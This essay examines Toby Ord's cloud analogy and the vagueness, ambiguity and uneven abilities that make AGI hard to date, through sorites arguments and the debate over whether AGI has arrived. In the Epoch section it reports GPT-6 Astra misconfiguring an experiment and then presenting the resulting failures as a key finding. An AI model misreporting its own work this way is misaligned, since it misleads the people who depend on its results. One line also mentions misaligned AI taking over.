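# Ord's cloud analogy: vague concepts and the dating of AI transitions

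## Ord's cloud analogy and the claim it defends

The cloud analogy compares advanced artificial intelligence to a cloud on a mountainside. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, set it out in *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning when nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive. The research organisation Forethought carried the essay in its newsletter, and Ord posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026. People use terms such as "artificial general intelligence" to name a future event, yet the event seems to have no moment at which it happens. The analogy deals with this preliminary difficulty, and Ord holds that such an event can still be worth forecasting and preparing for. The comparison has since been named the "Ord Cloud", a term that Brain Lenses' *Ord Clouds* attributes to Daniel Reeves, who writes AGI Friday.

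In Ord's analogy, a group of hikers on the ground can see a mountain that rises through the clouds to a snowy, sunlit peak. They talk about how amazing it would be to climb into a cloud, or to stand above the clouds and look down. After many hours of climbing they notice a faint haze, and Ord asks whether they are inside the cloud now. The mist gradually thickens until they can see only 10 metres ahead, and Ord asks again. Visibility drops to 9 metres, then to 8, and then starts to improve. An hour later only the slightest haze remains, and it is now unclear whether they are above the clouds. After another 30 minutes the haze has gone, and they all agree that they are.

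Ord leaves the questions he raises along the way unanswered. He does assert that the hikers were inside the cloud at some point and above it some time later, but he gives no time for either.

He then adds two details about equipment, and much of his argument depends on them. The hikers roped themselves together for the stretch through the cloud because they would not be able to see far, and they brought cameras because they knew they could take beautiful photographs from above. To make both decisions, they only had to expect poor visibility with clear air above it, not know where the cloud starts. A hiker who refused to talk about "inside the cloud" until somebody had surveyed its edge would not have prepared for the poor visibility and would have gone up without a rope.

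### The terms, and where they sit on the mountain

In discussions of AI, a *timeline* is a person's forecast of how long it will be until AI reaches some stated level. A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over many years, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Ord's own distribution is very wide, with a median of 2038.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is roughly AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Science News reports in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that the term at first meant an autonomous computer that could do anything a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind computing. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed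 a graded scale for a wide range of non-physical tasks. On this scale, a "competent" AGI beats the median skilled person, an "expert" AGI beats 90 per cent of skilled people, and a "superintelligent" AI beats everyone. More generally, *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at most or all cognitive work.

The term *transformative AI* defines AI by its effect on the world. Ord uses it for AI capable enough to change civilisation, and this is what he forecasts.

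In Ord's analogy, AGI and "human-level intelligence" are the cloud, and superintelligence corresponds to being above it. The essay doesn't place transformative AI on the mountain. Ord described transformative AI as "somewhere towards superintelligence" in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026. That would put it around the upper edge of the cloud, where the mist is thinning.

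Unlike AI forecasters, the hikers end up in clear air and can look back. When Ord writes that they were clearly inside the cloud at some point, he is describing a finished climb. For AI, people firmly agree only about early systems, for example, that a 1990s chess program was not AGI. It is still a prediction that everyone will one day agree AGI has arrived, though a fairly modest one if AI keeps improving.

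### The objection and the reply

Ord is answering the view that terms such as AGI are useless because nobody can say when they begin to apply. He attributes it to "many commentators" without naming any, but examples are easy to find. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was eager to say that AGI appeared imminent. By August he was calling the term not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In remarks printed in AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025), he explained that people define AGI differently, and that the same person often defines it differently on different occasions. He told the same audience that whether one declares victory in 2026 or in 2028 matters far less than the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes the complaint in *The term AGI is almost useless at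 this point*, and she also uses a cloud to make it, though her cloud consists of rival definitions.

Written out as an argument, the objection needs two premises:

- Nobody can say when AI becomes AGI.
- A term is useless if nobody can say when it begins to apply.

Ord accepts the premise about AGI. He says that different people mean different things by the word, and that even someone with a single definition might have trouble saying, after AI had crossed the threshold, in which year it did so. But he rejects the general premise about terms, and uses the mountain as a counterexample. Nobody can say when "inside the cloud" begins to apply to the hikers, but the phrase is still useful to them.

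A single counterexample is enough to sink a general premise. It is not enough to show that AGI resembles a cloud in the ways that matter, and for that Ord needs more. His reply in fact contains four claims, and someone could accept some of them and balk at others:

- A concept with clear cases on both sides of a blurred boundary is a sensible concept.
- Concepts of this kind can help people plan.
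- They help much less near the boundary.
- Forecasting when AI will reach a threshold still makes sense, with some added uncertainty because the threshold is vague.

The claim about clear cases is the easiest to accept, but it establishes the least. Clear cases show that a word is meaningful, but many meaningful words aren't useful. The hikers could also sort the path into brownish and greyish stretches, with clear examples of each and a long doubtful middle. Everybody would understand the distinction, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to pack.

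"Inside the cloud" is a useful concept because clouds bring fog, and people who cannot see their feet on a mountain get lost or fall. The claim about planning therefore depends on AGI's consequences. If AI of roughly human ability brings changes that people can prepare for, then AGI is like the cloud. If the changes depend on something else, such as the price of running the systems or the laws on using them, AGI might be closer to the brownish stretch of path. The analogy can't be used to tell which is the case, since Ord built the fog into the story. He seems aware of this, because he chooses the threshold for his own forecast by its consequences.

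Ord concedes a lot in saying that the hikers' concepts were "a lot more useful" on the ground, while they were planning their route, and "a lot less useful" in the debatable zones near the boundary. The post *AGI is Here*, by someone who heard Ord use the analogy at a conference, makes the same point with a different picture. "Which way is my house?" is a good question from across the city, a poor one in the yard, and a worse one indoors, because the person asking can no longer treat the house as a point.

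Ord thinks AI has already reached the haze. "It's already getting a bit misty," he wrote in March, citing a commentary published in *Nature* the month before. In that commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current systems qualify as AGI. Johnson writes for the University of California that they looked for increasingly demanding tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading language models had met the lower two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the highest. DeepMind rated AI lower on its own scale. Todd notes that even in the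 scale's 2025 update, DeepMind classed AI as "emerging" AGI rather than "competent". Ord would set the bar a bit higher than the *Nature* commentary does, but he called the matter debatable.

By July, four months later, Ord had moved further. He told 80,000 Hours that AGI was no longer quite the right thing to forecast, because AI had come too close to it. He still thought it a mistake to call the models of the day AGI, because they could not run a café profitably, as people ten years earlier would have expected an AGI to do. But he said he could not prove that someone who disagreed was obviously wrong. The cloud analogy would lead one to expect this, and it also means that the March essay's defence of "AGI" is largely a defence of how useful the word used to be. Critics who call the term useless *now* do not disagree much with Ord, who calls it markedly less useful up close. They disagree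 more over whether it was ever a good target and whether another vague target can replace it.

People can also accept that something has arrived without being able to date it. The novelist Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in January, declared that AGI was here and added, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". Sloan may be wrong that AGI is here, but the two claims are consistent. A hiker who can see only 8 metres ahead can likewise say that they are in a cloud without being able to say exactly when they entered it.

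Unlike the hikers, forecasters put probabilities on dates. Ord allows that vagueness adds "some inherent uncertainty" to any such forecast. A forecaster who knew every ability AI would have in every future year, and every effect it would have on the economy, might still be unsure which year to write down for "AGI". No further fact about AI would settle the question, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the vagueness of the concept. Ord also warns that people who compare their estimates need to make sure they are talking about the same version of the concept. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) includes "forecasting very different things while using the same words" in a list of fourteen common errors about timelines.

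### The threshold Ord chose

For his own purposes, Ord looks for the point at which AI brings about "civilisational changes". He gives three examples: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from it), it has made 50 per cent of people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He adds "Something like that" and is deliberately loose. When a reader pressed him, he granted that the examples are themselves vague and might not occur together.

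He picks this point because it matters for planning. For many purposes, people want their work to have its effect before AI changes the world this much, since work that comes to fruition afterwards is likely to suffer serious disruption. Ord's example from his own life is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from the first idea to a real effect on readers. If transformative AI arrives in the fourth year, most of that effort may be wasted. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called the threshold the deadline for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and, more broadly, for having one's impact. He contrasted it with an earlier stage, at which AI beats people at a number of things but there is too little computing power to run many copies of it. Someone deciding whether to begin a five-year project would gain a lot from knowing that the deadline falls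 in the early 2030s, but almost nothing more from learning the month.

The essay does contain a slip that affects how transitions are dated. The three examples are joined by "or", but a few pages later, Ord's probability distribution uses a definition of transformative AI with two conditions joined by "and". The AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, *and* it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Any world that meets both conditions already meets the looser test, so the "and" definition can't give an earlier date and might give a much later one. If AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable by 2033 but could not take over the world until 2036, transformative AI arrives by 2033 on the first definition and no sooner than 2036 on the second. This gap would remain even if every condition had a sharp edge, because it comes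 from the two definitions picking out different events, not from vagueness.

So a fuzzy boundary is only one possible source of disputes about when AI reached some stage. Some claims about timing seem to survive even if the boundary is fuzzy. "AI in 2010 was not AGI" looks safe, and "Transformative AI will probably arrive before 2050" looks like something a person can believe more or less strongly and plan around. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, and "The takeoff began in the third week of March" looks much more like "we entered the cloud at 11.42", which a better watch would not have helped the hikers to say.

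## Vagueness, ambiguity and uneven abilities

Philosophers widely agree that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. A man 1.8 metres tall, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more precisely wouldn't settle whether he is tall, because his height isn't in doubt.

Some doubtful cases have an answer. A boy may look borderline obese to his mother only because she is judging by eye. She can calculate his body mass index and consult a weight-for-height chart. If any method would settle the question, the boy was borderline only relative to the methods she had tried. An *absolute* borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle, and a word is vague only if it has such cases.

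The borderline zone has blurred edges too. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can name the minute when it begins. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where the haze begins on Ord's mountain.

### Other sources of disagreement

Many arguments about AI seem to be about a borderline case but have another cause. Most can be sorted by asking whether the argument would end if everyone agreed on the facts about the system, and whether it would end if everyone adopted one of the definitions already in use.

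If agreeing on the facts would end a dispute, the dispute came from ignorance rather than vagueness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of human work a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, stopped the experiment there. Nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business, but that has little to do with vagueness. Finding out would require letting the model try to run it.

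It is easy to give up on such questions too early. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but people tend to assume that there is no answer to where it begins. A person who calls a question about AI "just semantics" may be making the same mistake.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or only a young one, and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which. Borderline cases can't be settled so easily. Defining "child" as anyone under eighteen introduces a new, sharper concept and leaves the old one as vague as before. The term "AGI" can also be ambiguous. Toner points out that the original ChatGPT of November 2022 was well below human level in most ways but clearly "general" compared with earlier systems, each of which did one job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Two people could disagree over whether it was AGI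 because one meant "not confined to a single task" and the other meant "as able as a person". Explaining what they meant would resolve the disagreement.

In everyday speech, "vague" often means only "short on detail". An executive who predicts that AI will do "some office work" by 2030, without saying which work or how much, tells listeners very little. But the prediction may have no borderline problem, since AI clearly does some office work now.

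In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a harder kind of dispute, over what he called *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy. People use these words to praise something. The thing praised has several parts, which people weigh differently, and the rivals all trace their use of the word back to an example they all accept. Each side knows that others use the word differently and still defends its own use. "AI that benefits humanity" seems to be a phrase of this kind. Two people might agree that a system will halve the price of legal advice and put most solicitors out of work, and still disagree about whether it benefits humanity. Giving each of them a separate word wouldn't settle the dispute, because both believe they are right about what a benefit is.

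A term is vague when people can agree on its definition and the facts and still be unable to settle whether it applies. Suppose two people define AGI as AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and agree that a system can do 88 out of a fair sample of 100. One says that 88 is almost all of them, and the other says it isn't. They could agree to draw the line at 90, but that would be a decision, because the meaning of "almost all" gives no reason to choose 90 over 85.

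### Ord's cloud, Toner's cloud and Unger's

On the mountain in Ord's analogy, one property, the thickness of the mist, changes gradually. Everyone in the party means the same thing by "inside the cloud" and can judge equally well how far they can see, so their doubt at the cloud's edge comes from vagueness.

Toner's cloud is a scatter of points, each a different definition of AGI. Some of the definitions she collects require AI to match people, and others require it to exceed them. One that OpenAI has used requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills its training data did not cover. Pennachin and Goertzel, who wrote about AGI early on, wanted software with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Current AI meets some of these definitions and falls well short of others, which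 is what Toner means when she says it is now inside the cloud. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

Toner calls the concept of AGI "fuzzy" and also uses the word "vagueness", but most of what she describes is ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for telling the two apart. Someone who says that all bachelors are men loses no confidence on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, whereas someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy should lose some on learning that it is a borderline case. Toner imagines one speaker who uses "AGI" for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools, and another who uses it for AI that could run civilisation without humans. If the second speaker says that o3 is not AGI, learning of the first speaker's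 usage is no reason to retract the claim, just as the other meaning of "bachelor" is no reason to doubt that all bachelors are men.

"Mostly ambiguity" is still the right description, because the definitions have borderline cases of their own, which makes each point in Toner's cloud a small cloud itself. For example, "most economically valuable work" leaves open how much work is enough and who sets the value.

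Toner's speakers could clear up most of their confusion in a minute by asking one another what they mean, if they noticed it, but Ord's hikers would gain nothing by asking what they mean by "cloud". Ambiguity that goes unnoticed is probably a worse problem than vagueness for anyone dating a transition, because two definitions can put the arrival of AGI decades apart, while a vague boundary might leave it uncertain by a few years.

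Peter Unger's 1980 paper "The Problem of the Many" contains a cloud example more famous among philosophers than either of these. Unger observed that a cloud that looks neatly bounded from a distance is, close up, a mass of droplets that thin out gradually at the edge. If one collection of droplets seems to be the cloud, the collection that leaves out a single droplet at the edge has just as good a claim to be it, and so do millions of others. Either they are all clouds, and the sky holds millions where people thought they saw one, or none of them is, and there are no clouds. Unger saw that the same reasoning applies to stones, tables and people.

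Unger's puzzle is about how many clouds there are and which droplets belong to each, whereas the hikers' question is about when a description applies to them. The hikers can ignore his puzzle while the mist is thick, because the candidate clouds differ only at the edges and a hiker deep in the fog is inside all of them. A sharper definition of "cloud" would not solve the puzzle. If a cloud were any body of droplets above an exact size and density, a huge number of overlapping bodies could still meet the definition.

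AI has a rough counterpart in the question of which thing counts as the AGI. Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model had critic agents review every word and fact-checkers compare its claims with the sources. "The system" here could be the model alone, the model with its tools or the whole group of agents, and these differ much more than two candidate clouds that differ by a droplet. Two people who agree about how capable an AGI must be can still disagree because they are assessing different things.

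### One altitude, many abilities

The main limit of Ord's analogy is that a hiker has one altitude, while AI has many abilities, which need not rise together. The altitudes of two hikers can always be compared, and a hiker who keeps climbing will leave the cloud behind. An AI system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, an unevenness researchers call *jaggedness*.

Even with only two systems, which one is "higher up" can depend on the subject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. These gaps are small.

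Much wider gaps opened between mathematics and ordinary office work in late 2026. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Astra had already helped to solve other long-open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test that Epoch runs.

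Two months later, Epoch published the results of testing six leading models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

In an earlier round, published in October, the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a score of 100 would mean Epoch could hand the task over, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at 65. The models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer.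 It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

The October round also gives a reason not to read too much into "none". Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. If staff remove tasks from the list as AI becomes able to do them, the list will always make AI look some way short of an employee. This doesn't explain away Astra's misread experiment, but it does mean that the November result covers only the tasks still on the list, not everything Epoch's staff do.

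Jaggedness is a fact about AI systems, so it is neither vagueness nor ambiguity, but it makes an existing ambiguity matter. Suppose that AI overtakes people at five kinds of work in 2022, 2025, 2027, 2033 and 2045 (the dates are invented). If AGI is AI that beats people at any one kind of work, it arrives on the earliest date, 2022. If it has to beat them at most kinds, it arrives on the middle date, 2027, and if it has to beat them at every kind, it arrives on the last, 2045. If AI overtook people at all five in 2027, the three definitions would give the same date, and few people would notice that they were different. Toner describes how the differences between definitions came to matter more. When it seemed that AI might advance evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, those differences looked as though they might not matter much.

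Choosing one definition does not remove the difficulty. Someone who settles on "most kinds of work" still has to decide whether mathematics is one kind or twenty, and whether an hour of accountancy counts for as much as an hour of surgery. Philosophers sometimes call this *combinatory* vagueness, because the doubt is about which mixture of features is enough. In the mountain example, the doubt was about how much of a single feature is enough. Testing each ability more precisely would not settle how much weight to give each one.

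The analogy can be partly repaired by treating AI as a party of climbers, one for each ability. Ord's hikers walk close together, so it makes sense to ask whether the party is in the cloud. The AI climbers are spread out along the path, with mathematics already above the cloud and running a business still inside it. Whether the party is above the cloud has no good answer until somebody specifies how many climbers must be above it. Ord's clear cases remain clear, since nearly every climber except chess was at the bottom in the 1990s, and one day they may all be at the top. But the stretch in between is much longer than it would be for a single hiker, and the cloud may be thicker for some climbers than for others.

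### Has AGI arrived? One dispute taken apart

In a *Nature* commentary of February 2026, Chen and colleagues declared that AGI is here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus published a short reply in the same journal, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version that Marcus published in his newsletter, accuses the commentary of mistaking good test results for general intelligence. The two sides contradict each other about AI much less than they appear to.

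The two sides also disagree about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models which do well in tests often fail when conditions change modestly, that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves, and that models struggle with long tasks. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, which nobody can check yet. Chen and colleagues take the test results as good evidence of ability. Further testing can settle much of this, and events since February have supported each side on some points. The reply played down AI's successes with the Erdős problems, a long list of mathematical questions, arguing partly that some had stayed open because they were obscure. That objection does not apply to Navier–Stokes. The doubts about reliability in real work have held up better, as Epoch's trials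 show.

The two sides agree that present-day language models lack goals of their own, but disagree about whether this rules out AGI. In a passage included in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discussed the commentary, Chen and colleagues grant that the models "do not form independent goals" but think this doesn't matter. They imagine an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked, and say it would still count as intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list the lack of persistent goals among the failings that rule AGI out. More evidence about the models could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides require different things of an AGI.

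Their definitions differ throughout. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist on what they take to be the original meaning, flexible and reliable competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. For support they turn to a formal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

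Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ in which the agent can earn rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula is precise and rewards breadth, but it sets no score above which an agent is "general". It also gives the same score to any two agents that behave identically, even if they work differently.

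That makes it an awkward source for the reply to cite, because the reply goes on to argue that behaviour is not enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria, and they stayed confident where the evidence was thin and the people were more cautious. These differences are a good reason to expect the models and people to behave differently in other situations. Whether they show that the models lack intelligence depends on what intelligence is.

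Both camps also complain that others have changed the standard. The reply says that people have weakened the definition of AGI, often as commercial incentives grew, while Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says the standard rises with every advance. Both could be right about different people. Chen told the University of California's Johnson that the debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar charge against the commentary, saying that it moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing. The philosopher Daniel Story objected at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics require a body, although humans use their bodies for many of their tasks. The definition also works only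 if human intelligence is general, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues question in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

Part of this is harder to resolve than ambiguity. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued at Daily Nous that an enormous look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent at all. For Maudlin, calling something intelligent means that it does what people do in a similar way, not just that it matches their output. He and the commentary both start from the example of human beings but disagree about which features of that example count. This is close to Gallie's description. Giving each side its own word would not satisfy either, because "intelligent" is a word of praise that both think they are using correctly.

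Even with all of this set aside, a borderline judgement remains. Under the commentary's own definition, and granting that current models can do a great many cognitive tasks and sometimes make confident mistakes, it is unclear how often a system may be wrong and still be able to do a task, or how many tasks it may fail before it no longer does "almost all" of them. Chen and colleagues reply to the complaint about mistakes that people have false memories and biases too, but they concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They can consistently hold that the models are well past the blurred region, just as a person can be clearly tall although tallness has no minimum height. But Epoch's results make that position hard to defend if ordinary office tasks count. If the models are borderline, a flat "yes" and a flat "no" are both too strong. Mollick, who defines AGI as AI as good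 as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which seems about right for a borderline case.

Most of the dispute comes from definitions. If both sides adopted the commentary's definitions, they would still disagree about reliability, but that is a narrower question on which evidence could change their views. If both adopted the reply's, Chen and colleagues would have largely conceded, through their admission about goals, that the models of February 2026 fell short.

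### The "Super Intelligence" order

A word can also stop separating one thing from another when someone redefines it by decree. President Trump did this to "superintelligence" on 29 September 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order applies the new term to whatever American law already counts as AI. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so Super Intelligence now includes spam filters, one of Toner's examples of narrow AI.

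The order has made "superintelligence" ambiguous rather than vaguer, by adding a second meaning far broader than the old one. In the old sense, the word meant AI far more capable than people, and Toner had suggested in her essay that such AI was still distant enough for the word to be a useful pointer. In the federal sense, it covers all AI, as the term "AI" already did.

Existing legal definitions remain in place for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The agencies currently use both "AI" and "super intelligence". Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science" and that half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin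 Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

The double meaning could cause trouble in legislation. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the federal sense, such a ban would cover spam filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. His exception brings back the older meaning and the question of how close a model must come to count.

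## The sorites argument that AGI never arrives

One could argue that if nobody can say when AI enters the cloud, it never does. This argument resembles an ancient one about heaps. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. So two grains are not a heap, three are not, and after enough steps neither are a million. Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides (fourth century BC), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, August 2025 version).

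### Building the argument for AI

An AI version needs a scale with very small steps, and the length of tasks provides one. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. The argument then runs:

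1. A system that can finish only one-minute tasks is not AGI.
2. For every number n, if a system that can finish tasks of up to n minutes is not AGI, neither is a system that can finish tasks of up to n + 1 minutes.
3. So a system that can finish a century's work is not AGI.

At 2,000 working hours a year, a century's work is 12 million minutes, so the argument takes almost 12 million steps. Under premise 2, the *tolerance premise*, no single tiny step can turn a system that is not AGI into one that is.

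A sorites argument works only if a thing's place on the scale determines whether the word applies to it, and a system's place on METR's scale doesn't quite determine whether it is AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A system that could do a century's worth of programming but had no judgement might well fall short of AGI, and then the argument's conclusion would not be absurd. So the argument must be about an imaginary series of systems whose abilities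 all rise together, with "tasks" covering every kind of cognitive work.

Minutes of time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't undermine the sorites argument, which requires only that the steps be small.

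The argument also runs backwards. A system that can finish a century's work is AGI. If a system with a horizon of n + 1 minutes is AGI, so is a system with a horizon of n minutes. So the weakest chatbot in use today, which can manage a one-minute task, is AGI. This version needs no new premise, because the tolerance premise rules out the same thing in both directions, namely a system that is not AGI next to a slightly stronger one that is.

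The same argument can be applied to a period of time. Suppose that on some day the world is clearly in the middle of a transition to advanced AI. A single day is too short to end such a transition, so the world is still in it the next day, and the day after that. Repeating this step about 365,000 times leads to the conclusion that the world will still be in the transition a thousand years later. The same reasoning applied backwards implies that the transition was already under way in ancient Egypt.

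### Three conclusions people draw

Arguments like these lead people to conclude that AGI will never arrive, that the concept is empty, or that there is no fact about exactly when it arrives.

The argument does not support "AGI will never arrive", because its tolerance premise supports "AGI arrived with the first chatbot" equally well. Anyone who accepts that premise has to say that either every system in the series is AGI or none is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different objection by the logician George Boolos, that such premises imply enormous steps as well as small, plausible ones. In the AI case, the premise implies that if a one-minute system is not AGI, neither is a system that can finish a century's work, a claim few people would accept on its own.

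Some philosophers have concluded that vague concepts are empty. In 1979 Unger argued that words like "heap", "bald" and "rich" strictly apply to nothing. He kept the tolerance premise and gave up the clear case, denying that even a million grains make a heap. A critic of AGI cannot easily apply this argument to that term alone. "Company", "job" and "useless" are also vague, so if vagueness makes "AGI" empty, it makes them empty too, and then no company has ever built anything and no term is useless. Unger also granted that it is useful to talk as if there were children, although on his view there strictly are none. Even if he was right, Ord could still say that "AGI" helps people plan.

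Some arguments that "AGI" is an empty term don't depend on vagueness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term has no shared referent because researchers have used so many non-equivalent definitions. This objection concerns ambiguity and contested concepts, and it would hold even if every definition were exact.

The *continuum fallacy* is the mistake of inferring, from the lack of a sharp line between two things, that there is no real difference between them. A fortune differs from small change although no single penny separates them. People who conclude from the blurred boundary alone that AGI will never arrive, or that the concept is empty, commit this fallacy. (Unger didn't, since he argued openly from the tolerance premise and accepted what it cost him.)

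Someone can believe there is no fact about the exact moment AGI arrives without making this mistake. They can agree that the one-minute system is not AGI and that the century-long one is, and deny only that any particular minute in between marks the change. Philosophers disagree about whether they are right.

### The trouble with rejecting the tolerance premise

Boolos's point makes the tolerance premise look hopeless, but rejecting it is awkward too. In standard logic, if it is false that one minute never makes the difference, then for some number n, a system with a horizon of n minutes is not AGI and a system with a horizon of n + 1 minutes is. Many people find this almost as hard to believe as the conclusion that AGI never arrives.

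Some of their resistance may have nothing to do with vagueness. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gives a comparable premise, "if n straws do not break a camel's back, neither do n + 1", which sounds just as reasonable but is false. The fatal straw seems arbitrary, and people are reluctant to believe in arbitrary differences. The cases do differ, because we can see which straw breaks the camel's back, but nobody expects to see which minute made a system AGI.

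The main theories of vagueness differ over how to resolve this problem. To compare them, suppose that everyone has adopted a single definition of AGI, and that AI clearly fell short of it at the start of 2025 and clearly met it by the end of 2040. In between, AI improved by tiny steps, and from roughly 2029 to 2033 it was unclear whether AI met the definition. "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040" then means that AI was not AGI at the start of 2025 and was AGI at the end of 2040. "There was a first day of AGI" means that on some day AI was AGI but had not been the day before.

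### Epistemicism: a hidden boundary

Epistemicists accept that one minute makes the difference. They hold that the tolerance premise is false, but that people cannot find out where it fails. The logician Timothy Williamson (2016) argues that when grains are removed one by one from a heap of sand, there is a stage at which removing one more leaves no heap, but nobody can recognise that stage when it comes. For Williamson, vagueness is a kind of ignorance that no experiment can remove, so on this view no test of a borderline system would reveal whether it was AGI.

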